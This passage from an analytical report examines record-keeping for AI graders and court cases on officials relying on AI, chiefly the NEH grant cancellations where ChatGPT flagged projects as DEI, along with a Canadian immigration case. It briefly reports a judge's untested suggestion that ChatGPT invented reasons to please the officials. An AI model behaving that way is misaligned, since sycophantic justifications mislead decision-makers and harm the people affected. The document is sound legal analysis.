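Officials rationalise too. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment may have done so when they left the defendant's character out of their written reasons. Records can also be deliberately misleading. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

The Regulatory Review accepts that courts cannot know what an official was thinking and so check the procedure instead, but it argues that this compromise suits people better than AI. Officials swear an oath, whistleblower laws protect staff who speak up, and freedom of information laws expose internal documents. A government also has to rely on fallible people, but it can choose not to use a model.

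These differences don't all favour the official. The census case depended on evidence of earlier conduct, and a grader that reads one prompt leaves no such evidence. But an auditor can rerun the grader, so weak explanations matter less, as long as somebody keeps what is needed to repeat the grading.

### What should a grading record contain?

Brandes proposes that a reader who has only the record, and the items it cites, should be able to explain a decision, see the limits on its use, work it out again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Applied to an AI grader, this suggests keeping:

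- the item exactly as the grader received it, including any name, date or other label;
- the full prompt and the version of the rubric, with the criteria in their original order;
- the model version, its settings and the date;
- the verdict on each criterion, with the passage that supports it or a note of what is missing;
- the original explanation, and whether the grader wrote it before or after the verdict;
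- results from regrading the item and from counterfactual edits with the same grader and rubric;
- any change a person made to the mark, and that person's reasons;
- what the score may be used for, and how someone can challenge it.

Keeping the exact input matters more than keeping a long explanation. If *The Silent Judge* had kept only the explanations, nobody could have discovered that the labels existed.

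Filling in every field does not guarantee a good record. Brandes tested a format for decision records whose automatic check accepted a record with the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge all blank. No check on the record alone can detect a false statement. Real records have similar gaps. Of 25 statements that online platforms published to justify restricting content or accounts, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule.

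If a pupil appeals months later, the supplier may also have withdrawn the model that marked the essay. An exam board should therefore run its tests while the model is still available, because afterwards the explanation may be the only evidence of how the grader reached its verdict.

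## What have courts done when officials relied on AI to sort cases?

In March 2025 two US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She had the prompt, ChatGPT's answers and the officials' sworn testimony, so her opinion shows in unusual detail how an AI's output became a government decision.

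### How the officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965, funds research, books, museums and archives. Expert panels review each proposal, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. On 20 January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

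Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up that January. Neither had experience managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants". He then sent ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a reply of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and then gave an explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

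ChatGPT was in effect a grader with a one-line rubric. The words "at all" set no minimum, so even the faintest connection was enough for a yes. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation may not have influenced the verdict.

Fox pasted the explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent it to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version of the letter cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

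### Was the question proper, and did the answers follow from it?

The two-level test from earlier in this report helps separate what went wrong, though McMahon did not use it. The first level is whether the statute allowed the criterion. Congress told NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American cultural heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. It also told the chair to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE therefore treated something Congress had told the agency to value as a defect.

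Those provisions concern awarding grants, not cancelling them, as McMahon acknowledged. But the provisions on existing grants don't help the government either. They cover whether recipients have reported properly and fulfilled the purpose of the award, and don't authorize anyone to cancel grants because of their subject.

The second level is whether ChatGPT's answers followed from the question. Some did and some did not:

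| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | The event affected Black civil rights | Yes, as Fox understood DEI |
| Recovery of damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | The project concerns Jewish thought | Only if any study of a minority's religion counts |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and waste programmes | The industry persuaded officials to favour plastics, followed by "#DEI" | No |

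Fox testified that ChatGPT was right about the Colfax film because the film was "focused on a singular race". If the criterion meant what he took it to mean, ChatGPT applied it accurately and the criterion itself was at fault. In the plastics answer, however, ChatGPT summarised the project correctly but gave it a label that nothing in the summary supports.

The ancient writings project falls in between. It used specialised imaging to read deteriorated manuscripts, which most people would not call DEI. But the prompt asked whether the project related to DEI "at all" without defining DEI, so it is hard to say the grader was wrong to answer yes, and an auditor would have more reason to blame the prompt than the grader.

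In other cases a single word may have been enough for ChatGPT to link a grant to DEI. A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT found this "aligned with DEI principles". McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please the officials. Nobody tested this, and the loose question could also explain the answers. ChatGPT also answered no to some descriptions, so it did not always supply a reason to cancel. The opinion lists many absurd answers but does not estimate how common they were.

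Better answers from ChatGPT would not have made the cancellations lawful. If Fox had written a careful definition of DEI and ChatGPT had applied it perfectly, the plastics historian might have avoided the label, but the Colfax film would still have lost its grant for an unlawful reason, and to people who had no power to cancel it. McMahon made the same point when she allowed the grantees to sue as a group: "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct."

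Fox's loose prompt would have mattered more if Congress had barred NEH from funding DEI projects and the chair had used it to enforce the ban. The criterion and the decision-maker would both have been easier to defend, so the plastics historian's best argument would have been that the answer to the prompt did not follow from the criterion.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon gave three grounds:

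- **The First Amendment:** the government discriminated against grantees because it associated their projects with DEI, or their grants with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection under the Fifth Amendment:** it selected grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation.
- **Lack of statutory authority:** DOGE made the decisions, although Congress had given it no power over NEH grants.

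The free speech ground depended on whose speech the grants paid for. A government may choose its own message, and Congress may limit what a programme funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept abortion out of a federal family-planning programme because Congress had restricted the money in that way. McMahon found that NEH grants support private expression. Recipients can hold the copyright in their work, and the agency's own terms require a notice that the views in it do not necessarily represent NEH's. Congress had also passed no restriction on DEI. Even a mistaken label could violate the First Amendment, because the violation depended on how the government perceived the project.

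On equal protection, the government argued that it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon replied that a project's focus on a racial or religious group does not show whether the project has merit or is wasteful, and that DOGE had never compared the merit of the grants.

For the finding on authority, the judge had to determine who made the decisions, not just who signed the letters. McDonald testified that he made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants were kept and others cut. His emails and the officials' own testimony that they had overruled him persuaded her that DOGE had decided.

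She did not decide whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The other grounds already justified the same relief. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had also cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and some of the plaintiffs accepted that the orders appeared to block these claims.

The ruling therefore does not apply the rule in *State Farm* against relying on factors that Congress did not intend an agency to consider. Some of its language comes close to that rule. McMahon wrote that Congress had made diversity "directly relevant" and DOGE had treated it as disqualifying, but she used that point to support her findings on free speech and authority. A claimant whose only complaint is that an agency used a vague prompt cannot cite this case as holding that the resulting decision was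 arbitrary.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. NEH can still act against individual grants on lawful grounds.

### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases and blaming the chatbot. She held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when it adopts them as part of its official actions.

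This conclusion was easy to reach because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word. Although Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, neither he nor the government could identify a single grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. When lawyers questioned him about specific answers, he defended several, including one about a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

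Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, takes the main lesson to be that language models are tools, not decision-makers. He argues that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. He also notes that claimants rarely have evidence of discrimination as blunt as they had here, where Fox typed the forbidden criterion into the prompt. If Fox had asked whether each project "fits the agency's priorities", ChatGPT might have flagged many of the same grants, and the claimants would have found the reason much harder to prove.

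Courts will also find it harder to attribute an AI's reasons to an official who does some real checking. Suppose Fox had read every application, rejected half of ChatGPT's answers and written his own reasons for the rest. He would still have been responsible for the decisions, but a court could not have assumed that ChatGPT's reasons were his. The court would have had to work out how much the answers had influenced him, as courts do when an official receives flawed advice from a colleague.

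### The appeals

The humanities case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the court is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection.

A similar case, *Thakur v. Trump*, has already reached the Supreme Court. University of California researchers brought it, and McMahon cited it in support of her own ruling. In August 2026, *Trump asks Supreme Court to let him terminate DEI research grants* (Guillén, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the justices to overturn a ruling that ending grants as "DEI" violated the First Amendment. One of the grants was for a $1.3 million study of how wildfires affect communities of color. In November the justices declined to hear the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research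 grants*), and none of them publicly dissented or commented (Meeting the Moment, *Year 2, Week 47*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not mean that the justices agree with it.

Other judges may not accept the free speech argument. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* describes a hearing at which appeals judges questioned whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. McMahon's finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on the free speech argument.

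### Canada: an officer decided, so the software was irrelevant

A Canadian court took a much narrower view of software's role in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An immigration officer at the embassy in Turkey had refused the applicant a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The officer had used Chinook, a government program the applicant described as a form of AI. The applicant argued that the decision could not be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input and how it affected outcomes.

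In *Decisions made by AI*, Falco (2025) quotes Canada's Federal Court as calling the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and judicial review is about whether a decision was fair and reasonable. Falco, a practising lawyer, says demands for information about the AI behind a decision have so far failed in Canadian courts, though he expects one to succeed eventually.

The court's approach has some merit. If an officer reads the whole file and gives sound reasons, it may not matter which program displayed it. The applicant had also raised general doubts about Chinook's reliability, and the passage Falco quotes mentions no specific error that Chinook had caused.

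But the fact that an officer decided does not show what influenced the officer. A program that summarises a file could leave out the evidence that the applicant has a job to return to, and the officer would then overlook a relevant consideration without knowing it. The argument that an official made the decision would also have helped the American government, because McDonald's name was on the termination letters. A judge who asked only who had formally decided would never have considered ChatGPT's role.

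The two cases also differed in what the claimants could see. The American government at first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. McMahon found that they did not explain how anyone had selected the grants, and ordered the government to produce more. The use of ChatGPT became part of the record only after the government produced about 3,700 further documents. The applicant in *Haghshenas* got no such disclosure. Without details of how the officer had used Chinook, he could hardly show that it had affected his case, but the court treated its use as irrelevant.

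### What could an experiment prove in court?

McMahon's opinion does not mention anyone rerunning ChatGPT. The nearest thing to an experiment is her comparison of two projects involving veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature. She concluded that the difference was race.

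The comparison is a weak test because the projects differed in more than race. One was about recognising veterans' service and the other about reading. The conclusion is convincing mainly because ChatGPT's explanation referred to the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and Fox had testified that a focus on any ethnicity made a project DEI.

A counterfactual edit would isolate the cause better. A claimant could replace "Chinese American" with "Texan" in the first description, change nothing else, and send both versions to the same model 100 times each with Fox's prompt. If *p*₁ is the share of yes answers with the original wording and *p*₀ the share after the edit, then:

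share of the original yes answers that depended on the wording ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

Suppose the original gets 96 yes answers and the edited version gets 12. Then at least 84 of the 96 yes answers, or 87.5%, depended on the reference to Chinese Americans. If the test reproduces the original conditions, the reference very likely changed the answer in this claimant's case.

An average across many grants is weaker evidence about any single grant. Suppose references to ethnicity raise the share of yes answers from 50% to 60% across 1,000 descriptions. That would be good evidence that the tool is biased. But by the same formula, the reference may have made the difference in as few as one in six of the yes answers, which is not enough to show that a particular claimant probably lost because of it.

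Even a well-designed test may not reproduce the AI's original answer. The model may have changed since then, and an earlier message in the same conversation could have affected the answer, so the claimant ideally needs the whole conversation, not just the prompt.

The claimant also has to connect ChatGPT's answer to the decision. This was easy when the answer was yes, because Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list. But a no gave a grant little protection. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. By McMahon's count, the review had marked 1,057 grants as DEI, so some 400 lost their funding without the label. A claimant who proved only that ChatGPT had mislabelled their project could expect the government to reply that DOGE would have cancelled the grant anyway. That argument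 failed here because the other reason for cancelling, the grant's association with the previous administration, was also unlawful.

How useful an experiment is depends on the legal claim. McMahon found that the officials had openly classified grants by race and other protected characteristics, so the claimants did not need statistics. Where a tool only produces worse results for one group, an equal protection claim also requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. An experiment can show that a model marks down applicants with certain names, but not that the official who used it wanted that result. Such evidence better fits a claim that the agency relied on an irrelevant factor, because that claim does not require such proof. For cancelled grants, though, the Supreme Court's emergency orders have left it unclear which American courts can hear that claim.

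The parties may also dispute whether the judge can consider the experiment, because American courts normally review only the administrative record. A claimant could argue that the test only helps to show how the agency's own tool worked and offers no new reason for the decision. That argument is stronger if the record leaves out the tool, as the first 27 documents did.

An experiment might be most useful before trial, when it could give a judge a reason to order disclosure. The applicant in *Haghshenas* might have had a stronger request if he could have shown that changing one irrelevant detail in a file changed what Chinook displayed or recommended. But a claimant needs access to the program to run such a test, which is easy to get when officials put grant descriptions into ChatGPT but not normally available for the government's internal software.
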